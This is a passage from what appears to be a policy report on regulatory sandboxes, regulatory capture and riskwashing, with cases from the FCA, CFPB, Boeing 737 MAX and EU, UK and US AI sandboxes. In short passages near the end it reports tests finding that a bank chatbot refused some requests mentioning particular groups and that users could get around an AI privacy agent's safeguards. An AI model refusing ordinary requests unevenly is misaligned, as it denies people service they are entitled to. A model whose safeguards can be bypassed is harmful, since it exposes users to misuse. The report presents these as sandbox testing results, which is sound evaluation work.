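Carpenter and Moss doubt that even the strongest American case, the board that once decided which airlines could fly which routes, fully meets this standard. They accept that insisting on intent will miss some real capture, but think false diagnoses are more common. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or replaced, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good but less than it should. Proof that firms had shaped a sandbox to their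 advantage would therefore not automatically be a reason to close it.

Japan's electric scooters show how the standard applies. Intent is usually the hardest part to prove, but a sandbox makes it easy because firms apply in writing and name the rule they want changed. The scooter companies wanted looser rules and ran trials to support their case, and parliament then loosened the rules. It remains to be shown whether this served the public interest. Somebody would have to weigh injuries against the value of the rides, using a measure chosen in advance. If the scooters do more good than harm, the sandbox worked as intended.

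Most writing on capture stops well short of this. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), for instance, argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology moves fast, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. These conditions give companies an opportunity to capture regulators, but Carpenter and Moss compare inferring capture from such evidence to convicting a son of murder because he had argued with his father a few days earlier.

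Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I Just Cannot Get You Out of My Head*, came closer to measuring a mechanism. They surveyed supervisors at the two Dutch agencies that oversee finance, asking, for example, whether criticism of the financial sector felt like a personal insult. Supervisors who had worked longer in finance identified with it more, although the correlation was weak (0.17). Those who identified more also expected their boss to rate their work lower. This link disappeared among people with a strong sense of belonging to the supervisory profession, which suggests that agencies can counteract it.

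Veltrop and de Haan describe the supervisors who came from finance as more lenient, but they had no data on how any supervisor treated a bank. A low mark for completing one's duties could have many other causes. Kwak concedes that proving that cultural capture decided a policy will usually be impossible, because an official who sides with industry nearly always has a respectable argument for doing so.

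### Where sandboxes are vulnerable

Regulators often negotiate sandbox terms privately with individual firms. Competitors outside the sandbox get none of the relief or advice and may not know the terms. Knight and Mitchell, in *The Sandbox Paradox*, call this risk regulatory privilege. This favouritism differs from the capture Stigler described because it may harm the rest of the industry too.

The regulator also gains a stake in how well participants do. Britain's FCA has reported how many of its sandbox firms survived, and South Korea's financial regulator has counted the jobs its own participants created and the venture capital they raised. An agency that measures its sandbox this way looks worse each time it closes a trial, even when that is the right decision.

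Some agencies have an explicit duty to promote the industry they regulate. In 2023 Parliament gave the FCA a secondary objective of supporting Britain's growth and international competitiveness. The SANDBOX Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would let the White House science office overrule agencies that refuse AI companies a waiver.

When regulators compete for firms, oversight can suffer. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the US Office of Thrift Supervision got its funding from fees paid by the institutions it regulated. According to Kwak, it seems to have tried to attract them by promising lax treatment, and it let the lender IndyMac backdate a capital injection to look healthier than it was. Sandboxes seldom depend on participants' fees, but governments compete to host fintech and AI companies.

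Close contact adds to the problem, since a case officer who has spent months helping design a test probably wants it to succeed. Still, most FCA participants were start-ups that stayed for six months and had little prestige and few lucrative jobs to offer. Kwak's mechanisms should be much stronger where the same few rich and admired companies return year after year, as frontier AI developers would.

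### Riskwashing

Brown and Piroska (2021), in *Governing Fintech and Fintech as Governance*, make a different accusation, that sandboxes are a form of riskwashing. By analogy with greenwashing, a regulator riskwashes when it makes a company's products seem less risky through activities that only superficially resemble real efforts to assess and reduce risk. Officials can do this without intending to help anyone, so riskwashing can happen without capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense.

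They blame three features of the FCA's sandbox. Small tests on selected customers can't reveal effects on the financial system. Outsiders can't follow the discussions between officials and the firm, which makes it easy to present the risks selectively. And officials who helped shape a product can't judge it independently at the end.

Brown and Piroska's evidence comes mostly from the FCA's own policy papers and from accounts by journalists and advisory firms. The FCA's sandbox team declined to answer their detailed questions. Without customer data, Brown and Piroska could explain how riskwashing might work but not show that it had led anyone to misjudge a product.

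The rise in British firms' funding supports part of the argument, since it suggests that admission reassures people. But the reassurance is misleading only if the checks behind it are poor, and some of the FCA's were substantial. Extra capital and reviews by qualified advisers reduced the risk to customers in the test, so it is hard to argue that these measures only appeared to reduce risk.

Brown and Piroska make a stronger argument about risks to the whole financial system, where they largely agree with Hilary Allen. They also call the sandbox hands-off while complaining that officials are too deeply involved in developing products. Both could be true if officials focus on individual firms and neglect the system, but the remedies conflict, because keeping officials further from firms would protect their independence but leave them knowing less.

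A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show people the same product with and without a note that it had been through a sandbox, ask them how risky it looked, and compare their answers with later complaints and losses.

### Refusals, early endings and enforcement

If sandboxes made regulators deferential to firms, we might expect regulators to refuse few applicants, close few trials and rarely punish participants. The FCA turned away almost three-quarters of applicants up to the end of 2023, but a selective agency may still indulge the firms it admits.

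Figures on what happens after admission are much scarcer. A low number of penalties would also be ambiguous, because a waiver or a no-action letter removes many of the grounds for a penalty.

In December 2020 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gave Payactiv, a company that lets employees draw wages before payday, a sandbox approval that temporarily protected it from liability under a federal lending law. CFPB (2022) reports that the agency warned Payactiv on 3 June 2022 that it might end the approval, because the company had wrongly suggested that the agency endorsed its products. The warning came from the agency's enforcement office, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB terminates Payactiv sandbox approval order* (2022). Payactiv then asked the CFPB to end the approval early so that it could change its fees without waiting for the agency's review, and the CFPB agreed.

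A firm did present sandbox approval as an endorsement, and the regulator objected. However, the approval came in the last weeks of the first Trump administration and the objection came under the Biden administration. In May 2022 the agency had already said it would back away from such protections because they were ineffective, according to eMarketer's *Payactiv asks CFPB to terminate safe harbor protections*. The dispute may have had more to do with the change of leadership than with sandboxes.

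The Payactiv case also shows how little control a regulator can have. Payactiv gave up its legal protection but stayed in business, and the CFPB lost the right to review its fees in advance. The CFPB ended special treatment for the lender Upstart in the same month. PYMNTS's *Payactiv news and trends* reports that the two made up more than 20% of the firms with such arrangements, so there were fewer than ten, too few to reveal a pattern.

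### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft certification is a comparison with much higher stakes. Boeing's 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

The FAA doesn't have enough staff to check every part of an airliner, so American law lets it delegate checks to the manufacturer's employees. They act for the FAA while the manufacturer pays them. Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, eventually including the safety assessment of MCAS.

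Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, then made it more powerful and extended it to low speeds. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. In a January 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials. (A jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.) MCAS was therefore missing from the pilots' manuals. Boeing had a commercial reason to keep training requirements low, because airlines did not want to pay for simulator sessions.

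Officials who have been deceived may still be trying to do their job, so deception is different from capture. A 2020 investigation by the House transportation committee found something closer to capture. FAA managers had overruled their own engineers after Boeing objected to the engineers' demands, including one about protecting the MAX's rudder cables. The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of its employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the engineers' judgement could serve as the measure of the public interest, and Boeing's objections as the industry's action. But the managers may have had good technical reasons for overruling the engineers, so the evidence of capture is not conclusive.

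The FAA had the legal power to act. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime. It warned pilots but let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, when most other countries had already done so.

In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but changed its terms:

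- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move the plane without a pilot's command, and face civil penalties if they knowingly withhold it.
- The FAA approves each employee who will act on its behalf.
- A manager who interferes with those employees breaks the law.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates work on a critical new design.
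- Outside experts had to review how Boeing and its delegated unit handled safety.

The experts reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and furloughs. Three years of legal reform had not removed the conflict of interest, because the people who checked Boeing's products for the public still depended on the company for their salaries.

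A sandbox normally exposes far fewer people to risk than an approved airliner does, and the officials who supervise it don't work for the firm. But the regulator may still be relying on an old description of a product that the company knows has changed, which was the weakness that mattered most with Boeing's MCAS software.

### Industry influence on AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with experts on AI policy. Most worked in American government, universities or civil society, with four interviews in Europe. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The channels of influence they mentioned most were:

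| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing what information officials see | 9 |
| Status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

The experts mostly feared that rules would be weak or absent, and only three discussed companies using AI regulation to affect competition. Most did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Nobody suggested that officials identified with the AI industry as Kwak says they did with banks, though several thought executives' fame and technical reputation swayed officials.

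These are counts of opinions, and the interviewer first showed people a table of possible channels, which may have prompted some answers. The interviews are more useful for their detail. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical points, where they have the most data and officials are at a disadvantage. A sandbox puts officials in this position. They spend months discussing how to run a test safely, and could easily lose sight of whether the rule protects people outside those discussions.

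*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, June 2026) sorts industry influence into 27 mechanisms and finds 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common types were shaping the public debate and evading or contesting existing law. Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency, but they state that they did not measure the extent of capture. Their count depends on what journalists chose to report, and it includes companies evading the law, which does not necessarily mean they have captured a regulator.

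Companies can also influence research before it reaches a regulator. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reports that a 2024 proposal for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the industry affiliations of five of its 17 authors.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined 2,664 public comments responding to 40 American requests for views on AI. Among comments of the same length, those from businesses supplied less evidence than those from other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies achieve information capture through public comments alone.

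This finding is reassuring about public comments, but less so about sandboxes. Anyone can respond to a public request for comment, so regulators can get evidence from a company's critics as well as from the company. In a sandbox, the main evidence is the firm's own test data, and a university can't supply a competing set. The study also counted citations, so it can't show whose comments changed a rule.

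### Cooperation backed by sanctions

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite answered the general worry about cooperation between regulators and firms in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They argued that regulators should begin with persuasion, because most firms respond to it and punishment breeds resistance. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up a pyramid of sanctions, from warnings to fines to loss of a licence, and comes back down when the firm complies. Persuasion works because the regulator can escalate to severe penalties.

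Ayres and Braithwaite saw that the conditions that help regulators and firms cooperate, such as repeated dealings and wide discretion, also help firms capture regulators. They therefore wanted public-interest groups to take part as a third party. A group would see everything the regulator sees, join the negotiations and be able to take firms to court itself. Firms might then try to win over the group instead, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted rival groups to be able to compete for its place.

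The 737 MAX shows the limits of the enforcement pyramid. The FAA had severe sanctions available, but key officials did not know about the change to MCAS, the plane's flight-control software. A government may also hesitate to use its strongest penalty on a company it depends on, and firms can recognize this. Outside groups would help with officials' lack of information only if they had the expertise to interpret the data, and companies will say that sharing it exposes trade secrets.

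Several safeguards follow from these cases:

- The regulator publishes the terms of each waiver, and its reasons for refusals, extensions and early endings. Competitors and researchers could then look for favouritism.
- Staff who did not advise the firm decide on enforcement and evaluate the trial, as the CFPB's enforcement office did when it challenged Payactiv.
- Firms must report accidents and important changes to the product, with penalties for leaving them out.
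- Firms may not advertise admission as approval.
- Waivers expire unless the regulator renews them, and similar firms can get the same terms.
- Outside groups see the test data, under confidentiality rules where necessary, and can challenge a decision.

Brown and Piroska would go further and give more bodies the power to block a decision. Japan already does something similar by involving both the minister responsible for the industry and the minister responsible for the rule. This makes it harder for a firm to get its way by winning over a single office, but it may also help explain why approvals there are slow and rare. Publishing the terms and using separate enforcement staff should cause much less delay than adding another veto.

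## What do AI sandboxes do today, and do they cover frontier models?

AI sandboxes mostly test applications, such as software that screens job applicants or renews prescriptions. The European Union (EU) protects participants from some fines but waives very few rules, while Utah and Texas can waive state rules for years. Neither approach offers much benefit to companies that train frontier models.

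### What the EU offers participants

Under the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, a company must show that a high-risk AI system meets requirements on accuracy, human oversight, cybersecurity and other matters before selling it. High-risk systems include software that filters job applicants or helps decide university admissions. The act also requires national sandboxes, which are mainly for companies preparing to show compliance. Joining is voluntary, and small firms get priority. Under draft EU rules, small firms also enter free, while larger companies may have to pay, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*.

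The company agrees a plan with the national authority and then tests its system, either in a simulation or on a limited group of real users. The legal terms come from Articles 57 to 59 of the act, which Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, analyses in detail:

- The authorities can't fine a company under the AI Act over the test, provided that it keeps to the plan and follows their guidance in good faith. They can still find that it broke the law.
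- The company remains liable for any harm that the test causes to other people.
- Consumer, equality and data protection laws still apply, and the agencies that enforce them keep their powers.
- A narrow exception lets some systems that serve the public interest process personal data, on conditions that companies may find burdensome.
- The authority can suspend a test, or end it if nobody can reduce a serious risk. It must then tell the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps to enforce the act.

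Article 57 also protects against fines under other laws if the agency responsible for those laws helped supervise the test and gave guidance. The arrangement resembles the FCA's no-action letter.

A company leaves the sandbox with an exit report on what it tested and learned. Officials and independent assessors must take the report into account favourably to speed up their checks, but it does not establish that the product complies. By contrast, a company that follows an official EU technical standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Once the standards are ready, following one could therefore put a company in a stronger legal position than spending months in a sandbox.

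The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending EU law that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the deadline for national sandboxes from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It also postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

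A sandbox that opens on the last permitted day will have four months to help makers of stand-alone systems before their duties begin. That is shorter than a single FCA test, though the old timetable left no gap. The delay also makes the protection from fines less valuable for now, because companies can't be fined for breaching duties that haven't taken effect.

### What European sandboxes have tested

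Spain's AI Act sandbox began testing in April 2025. It accepted 12 of 44 applicants (27%, the same share as the FCA accepted). The selection rules gave 20% of the marks for innovation or technical complexity. The systems include a credit-scoring tool, a program that transcribes emergency calls, facial recognition, an online age check and software that compares job applicants with a vacancy's requirements. Spain's data protection and medicines agencies also take part. The government planned to publish technical guides from the sandbox and a report on best practice, which could help far more companies than the 12 admitted.

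In August 2025 Spain was the only country with a working AI Act sandbox, according to European Parliament research reproduced in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026). Five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and sixteen had announced no plans. Shaping Tomorrow concludes that the programme is stalling, but the figures were almost a year old when it published them, so they can't show whether other countries had caught up by then. The Datasphere Initiative counts many more AI sandboxes, but it includes schemes unrelated to the AI Act, so the two counts don't contradict each other.

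Some of these sandboxes may mainly give legal advice, while others also run technical tests. Researchers in Luxembourg did the testing in one European pilot, and their results contributed to an official exit report. In *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026) describe working with tools that each report results in their own format, such as one that measures accuracy and another that looks for bias. This makes it hard for officials to compare trials, although the act expects the AI Office to collect findings from all of them.

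The researchers wrote open-source software that converts the results to a common format and produces separate reports for officials, engineers and lawyers. The pilot tested only part of it, mainly the functions that combine and report results. The software also keeps a tamper-evident log so that a regulator can check that nobody altered a result between the test and the report, but so far the log covers only two of the software's components.

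### Capacity, coordination and demand

Ahern expects national sandboxes to face three difficulties: capacity, coordination and attractiveness to companies.

Staffing is a problem because a national authority needs people who understand the technology, product safety and fundamental rights. The authority also has to work with every other agency whose laws a system might break. Fintech sandboxes took a lot of staff time even though they covered only one industry. If officials can't follow how a system works, companies may stop trusting their advice.

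The coordination problem arises because 27 countries will interpret the same act. If one country's officials read a requirement more leniently than others, companies can take their products there, which Ahern calls sandbox arbitrage. A government that wants to attract AI companies has a reason to let this happen, much as the American thrift regulator did before 2008. Officials may also give advice that conflicts with the EU's delayed technical standards. The Commission's detailed rules for sandboxes should help, but Buscemi and colleagues still described them as a draft in October 2026.

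On 4 December 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, announced an agreement on common principles for sandboxes. Its recommendation asks countries to set clear terms on eligibility, liability, trade secrets and what happens after a test, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). It also asks for procedures to stop experiments that could cause harm, and encourages governments to run cross-border trials and evaluate them in similar ways.

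The Council's recommendation will probably do little for AI sandboxes directly. It isn't binding, and the Commission's proposal for it applied only to areas that EU legislation does not yet cover, according to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law. If the Council kept that limit, the recommendation does not apply to the AI Act's sandboxes. It also accepts temporary exemptions from legal requirements, so a company testing some other technology could get more relief than one testing AI.

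The proposal is still worth watching as an example of soft law. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, argues that it tries to simplify regulation from the bottom up, which makes it more than administrative tidying. The Commission made the proposal on 9 September, and governments agreed to it in less than three months.

Companies may also decide that a sandbox is not worth joining. They get no waiver or certificate, and they have to show trade secrets to officials who may also be dealing with their competitors. An inspection could reveal that a product is far from compliant. A large company can instead pay lawyers and test the product itself, and a small one can send questions to a free EU help desk. Ahern reports anecdotal evidence from advisers that well-resourced firms may do without a sandbox.

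Spain's experience is more encouraging, since it had almost four applicants for every place. But this was the first call for a new scheme with little competition from other countries, so demand may be lower when 27 national sandboxes are open.

Ahern discusses two ways to make sandboxes more attractive. One is compulsory insurance, which would compensate people harmed in a test and make the company's liability easier to bear. Britain used insurance to deal with liability for self-driving cars. The other is to let a successful test create a presumption of compliance. This would save companies from repeating checks, but it would bring back the problem of riskwashing.

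### Britain and Singapore

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. On 23 November 2026, it opened a mental health branch with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service. Developers of mental health AI tools can apply, and clinicians and people who have lived with mental illness will also take part. Participants get help working out what evidence regulators should expect from them. The announcement, MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026), mentions no exemption from medical device law.

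The project also lets NICE experiment, because its part takes place in a unit that tries out new ways of evaluating products without affecting decisions about real ones. This suits a regulator that isn't yet sure how to judge a technology, and few sandboxes give officials as much room to test their own methods.

The MHRA cites research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot for help with their mental health. Such a chatbot may count as a medical device if it has a medical purpose. A company that sells a therapy app as a treatment has a good reason to enter the Airlock, but there is much less reason for a company whose general-purpose chatbot people happen to use for the same thing, even though it may reach far more patients.

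In October 2025 the British government also proposed an AI Growth Lab, which would relax selected rules for supervised AI trials in several industries. This would go further than the Airlock and bring Britain's approach closer to that of the American states.

Singapore concentrates on testing. Its Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which opened in July 2025, brings together companies that use generative AI and specialist firms that test it. Companies join for technical help rather than a waiver of rules. Singapore's testing toolkit, AI Verify, combines automated tests with checks on how a company manages its system. Buscemi and colleagues rate AI Verify as the closest existing tool to what European sandboxes need, but find no documented way to combine its results with those of other tools.

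### Utah, Texas and the SANDBOX Act

American schemes rely much more on waivers. The table compares the two states' laws with the federal SANDBOX Act, a bill introduced in the Senate in September 2025. The descriptions of the state laws come from ETO's *Exploring State AI Governance in AGORA #2*, and the description of the bill comes from the libertarian Cato Institute.

| | Utah | Texas | SANDBOX Act (proposed) |
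|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Office of AI Policy | Department of Information Resources, with an AI council | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| Who may enter | Firms with the skills to test safely and a product whose benefits may outweigh the risks | Applicants that describe the system, its benefits and safeguards, and comply with federal AI law | Companies that identify the rules they want waived |
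| Legal relief | State rules named in an agreement | State rules that the scheme waives | Federal rules, with few limits on which |
| Longest term | 2 years | 3 years, with a possible extension | 10 years |
| What firms report | Consumer harm, privacy breaches and unauthorised use of data | Performance, risks and feedback, every quarter | Progress and safety, plus serious incidents within 72 hours |

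Utah negotiates each agreement separately. It can limit how many people use a product, which types of users have access and where the company operates, and it can require extra cybersecurity audits for riskier products. Officials can remove a participant at any time. One participant, the health company Doctronic, is testing an AI service that renews prescriptions, which Utah's usual rules on medical practice would not allow.

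The office must report its findings to a committee of the state legislature. According to *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026), the office also uses the trials to study where the state might need more regulation. This aim is broader than that of Japan, where the law directs ministers to relax or abolish rules after a trial but not to tighten them.

Texas law requires an annual report to the legislature on how many participants are testing AI, how their systems have performed and which rules should change. The state's AI council must also investigate regulatory capture and anti-competitive practices. This is a useful safeguard in principle, but the council also receives applications and can recommend removing a company, so it would partly be investigating a scheme it helps to run.

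Supporters of the SANDBOX Act argue that old rules block useful AI in heavily regulated industries such as health care, transport and finance. The Cato Institute likes that the bill covers every federal agency and every kind of AI. Cato cites the World Bank's survey, in which 88% of regulators said their sandboxes had attracted new innovators and 55% said they had lowered barriers to entry. These are regulators' opinions of their own schemes, so they are weak evidence, especially for a bill that allows much longer waivers than most sandboxes do.

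The institute's more original argument is that a permanent sandbox would let the government relax rules quickly in an emergency. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised vaccines through an existing emergency procedure, which shows the value of having legal powers ready in advance. But the FDA employed vaccine experts and reviewed the results of large trials first, whereas the SANDBOX Act would let the White House overrule the agency that knew most about a product.

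The Cato Institute also has serious doubts about the bill, which provides no money for what could be a large amount of work. A president could give a favoured company a ten-year advantage over its competitors, or use waivers to get around Congress. The institute suggests limits on the length and scope of waivers, and a way to veto both approvals and refusals.

Criticism from the other side of politics is harsher. *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, a September 2026 Center for American Progress report by Nicole Alvarez and Adam Conner, argues that the bill uses innovation as a pretext for broad federal deregulation. The two think tanks disagree about whether a federal sandbox is a good idea, but both think this one is too broad.

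The ten-year limit is the hardest part of the bill to defend. Two years is long enough to learn whether a product works, and after ten the waiver could be hard to end because a company may have built its whole business around it.

### Why frontier models fall outside

None of these trials tested a general-purpose model for severe risks, such as helping someone break into a power grid. Spain's participants brought tools for hiring and credit, and Doctronic brought a prescription service. Developers and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute do test frontier models for severe risks, but under voluntary agreements, without a sandbox's legal terms.

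The EU comes closest to offering a sandbox for frontier developers. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lets the AI Office open an EU-level sandbox for systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. According to a Council of the EU document, the Commission originally said the office would set one up from 2028. The final law does not require the office to do so.

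A frontier developer could therefore bring its chatbot to such a sandbox, if one opens, but the sandbox would test whether the chatbot complies as a product. The Commission supervises the underlying models separately, with the help of a code of practice. Smaller companies would also get priority, and many companies that build both a model and a product on it are very large.

The main obstacle is that a regulator has little to waive, because a developer in most countries can release a general-purpose model without permission, whereas a payments start-up needs a licence. Even the Cato Institute, which wants a federal sandbox, concedes that regulation has not significantly slowed consumer AI.

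The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on general-purpose models, so a developer might value protection from fines while it works out how to meet them. But the Act's sandboxes offer that protection for AI systems rather than for models. A frontier developer would also risk more than most participants, because its trade secrets are worth more and a serious fault would attract more attention.

Sandboxes also start too late to catch some risks. Ahern notes that they work best for products nearly ready to sell. A model may have dangerous capabilities as soon as it finishes training, and its developer may use it internally for months before there is a product to test.

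Testing applications is not a good substitute for testing the models themselves. If a health company builds a prescription service on another company's model, the state can limit how many patients use the service and have doctors check its decisions. But the state would have no reason to test whether the model can write computer viruses, and it couldn't stop the developer from selling the model to everyone else. The developer might also update the model during the trial, leaving officials with evidence about a version no longer in use.

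New binding duties would give frontier developers a reason to enter a sandbox, but they might do so to avoid those duties. If an American agency required safety tests before a model's release, a developer could apply under the SANDBOX Act to have that requirement waived for up to ten years. The government would gain a supervised trial but give up a rule that protected the public.

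## How quickly do regulators learn from trials?

Britain's sandbox for medical AI takes about a year from inviting applications to publishing its findings. When trials have led to new laws, as with Japan's scooters and drones, the process has taken about four years. A company in a trial, by contrast, can change its product within weeks.

### One cycle, stage by stage

A full learning cycle has six stages: admission, trial, analysis, publication, rule change and compliance. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) gives enough dates to time most of them for the second round of the AI Airlock, the medical sandbox:

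- Admission took almost four months. The agency opened applications on 23 June 2025 and announced the seven participants, chosen from 51 applicants, on 16 October.
- The trial took about seven months. Officials and companies spent two to three months writing test plans, and the three participants with full programmes then tested for about five months.
- Analysis took about a month.
- Publication came in June 2026, a year after the call for applications.
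- Rule change had not happened by then. The report recommended new guidance, and a separate national commission, which drew partly on the Airlock, published its own proposals on 10 September. The government accepted all 44 of them on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).
- Compliance can't start until there is something new to comply with. For Japan's scooters, it took another 15 months for the amended law to take effect.

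Choosing participants and planning the tests took longer than running them. Selection and planning look like the best places to save time, because the Airlock's technical experts thought the testing was too short and wanted it to last 6 to 12 months. The government has now funded the Airlock for three years instead of one, so staff may have less of it to rebuild for each round.

### How long documented cases took

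| Case | Start | Latest milestone | Months | Rule changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooters, Japan | Sandbox opened, June 2018 | Law amended, April 2022 | 46 | Yes, in force after 61 months |
| Drones over populated areas, Japan | First Level 3 deliveries, November 2018 | New law in force, December 2022 | 49 | Yes |
| Drones beyond the pilot's sight, US | BEYOND began, October 2020 | No final rule by 3 December 2026 | 74 so far | **No** |
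| FCA's first fintech cohort, UK | Applications opened, June 2016 | Lessons report, October 2017 | 16 | **None recorded** |
| AI Airlock pilot, UK | Applications opened, September 2024 | Report, October 2025 | 13 | **Not by the time of the report** |
| AI Airlock phase 2, UK | Applications opened, June 2025 | Report, June 2026 | 12 | **Not by the time of the report** |
| Doctronic's prescription renewals, Utah | Announced, January 2026 | Trial under way in 2026 | Up to 24 for the trial alone | **None recorded** |

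The Airlock pilot's dates come from MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The scooter figure is a maximum because it is counted from the date the sandbox opened. "None recorded" means the published accounts do not attribute any rule change to the trial, though it may still have influenced officials informally.

The table can't show whether AI and fintech sandboxes work faster than transport trials, because the short cases are measured only to publication, while the long ones include the time taken to make a law. The government accepted the commission's proposals almost a year after the Airlock's findings became public, and accepting a proposal does not itself change a rule.

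### How many models fit into one cycle

During the 13-month Airlock pilot, OpenAI and Anthropic made seven major releases, not counting smaller updates. OpenAI released the full version of o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5, and Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. By autumn 2026, both companies were releasing major models roughly every two months. At that pace, one company would release about six models during a 13-month pilot, and about 23 in the 46 months Japan took to amend its scooter law.

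How much the speed of learning matters depends on the lesson. One participant in the Airlock pilot, AutoMedica, makes software that answers doctors' questions using official clinical guidelines. In a test of 436 questions, a model without the guidelines invented information 23 times, while AutoMedica's software never did. The result is useful but applies only to one product built on one model, and somebody would have to repeat the test after an upgrade.

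Other lessons last much longer. MHRA found in the second round that people tend to check an AI system's output less carefully once they get used to it being right. A better model won't make this finding obsolete, and might make the problem worse. Rules about what a company should report after an accident, to whom and how soon also have little to do with the model. Regulators learned from the Cruise crash that a company may leave out the most important fact, and that lesson would apply equally to an AI developer using a model that didn't exist in 2023.

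The comparison with scooters is also partly unfair, because each scooter trial needed a site, riders and supervisors, whereas officials who have built a good test for an AI model can rerun it on the next model fairly cheaply. They would still have to update the test as models improved.

### Why companies learn faster than regulators

*MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank in Luxembourg tested its customer chatbot for bias. Customer service staff wrote more than a hundred challenges in three languages, and the researchers ran thousands of tests. They found no open discrimination, but the chatbot refused some requests that mentioned particular groups while accepting very similar requests about others.

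The bank decided to fix the fault in its chatbot, which it could do without anyone else's agreement. It didn't have to tell a regulator, because the EU's AI Act requires formal reports only for more serious problems. Other banks with similar chatbots may therefore have to discover the same fault themselves.

Even if the bank had reported the fault, a regulator would still have needed to find out whether it was common, consult the companies that a new rule would bind, draft the rule and give them time to prepare. Buscemi and colleagues estimate that a company can adjust in days or weeks, national guidance may take months, and changes to European standards or legislation take years.

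Some of this delay is worthwhile. A company can reverse a bad fix the following week, but a bad rule binds everyone, including companies that had no part in the trial, until officials repeat the rulemaking process. The delay is harder to defend when nobody is working on the finding.

### How lessons reach the rulebook

MARLA stands for Map, Assess, Report, Learn and Adapt. First, lawyers and engineers turn a legal duty into something they can test. They then run the tests and report the results in a form that others can compare. Authorities pool the lessons from many cases. Someone then changes a testing method, a guideline, a standard or the law itself, and the cycle begins again. MARLA resembles METI's agile governance, but it starts from an existing legal duty rather than a goal that the participants set together.

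Companies, national authorities and EU institutions each run this cycle, and each level is supposed to pass its lessons to the one above. Covenance, an Italian start-up whose AI agent helps companies with privacy assessments, took part in a sandbox pilot in which legal experts played the role of the national authority. The tests showed that users could get around the agent's safeguards and that it performed differently in English, Italian and French. Covenance added safeguards and promised to test the agent in every language it would use.

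In the pilot, Covenance had to pay all the computing costs of the tests, which limited how many it could run. Sandbox evidence may therefore favour whatever richer companies can afford to test. Buscemi and colleagues warn that without a clear route to EU officials, this lesson for regulators would remain "an anecdote in a single exit report". They describe how it would reach those officials, but don't report that it did. They also acknowledge that their cases don't show that using MARLA improves the outcome.

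They do cite one gap in EU guidance, on labelling AI-generated content, that closed after the pilot found it. But the Commission was already working on the code of practice that closed it, so this isn't evidence that the pilot changed anything.

Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues (2026), in *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes*, are more concerned with why lessons fail to get through. They use a diagram from the sociologist James Coleman, known as Coleman's bathtub, in which rules at the top change how individuals at the bottom behave, and the individuals' combined experience may then change the rules. When the diagram is applied to the AI Act, the European Commission is at the top and companies are at the bottom.

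One company's experience is rarely enough to persuade the Commission, so national authorities, advisory bodies and standards committees have to combine it with that of other companies. These bodies also decide what to pass on, which gives industry another chance to influence the result. For example, companies with more money and expertise can have more say in technical standards, and may favour what is easy to implement over what protects people best.

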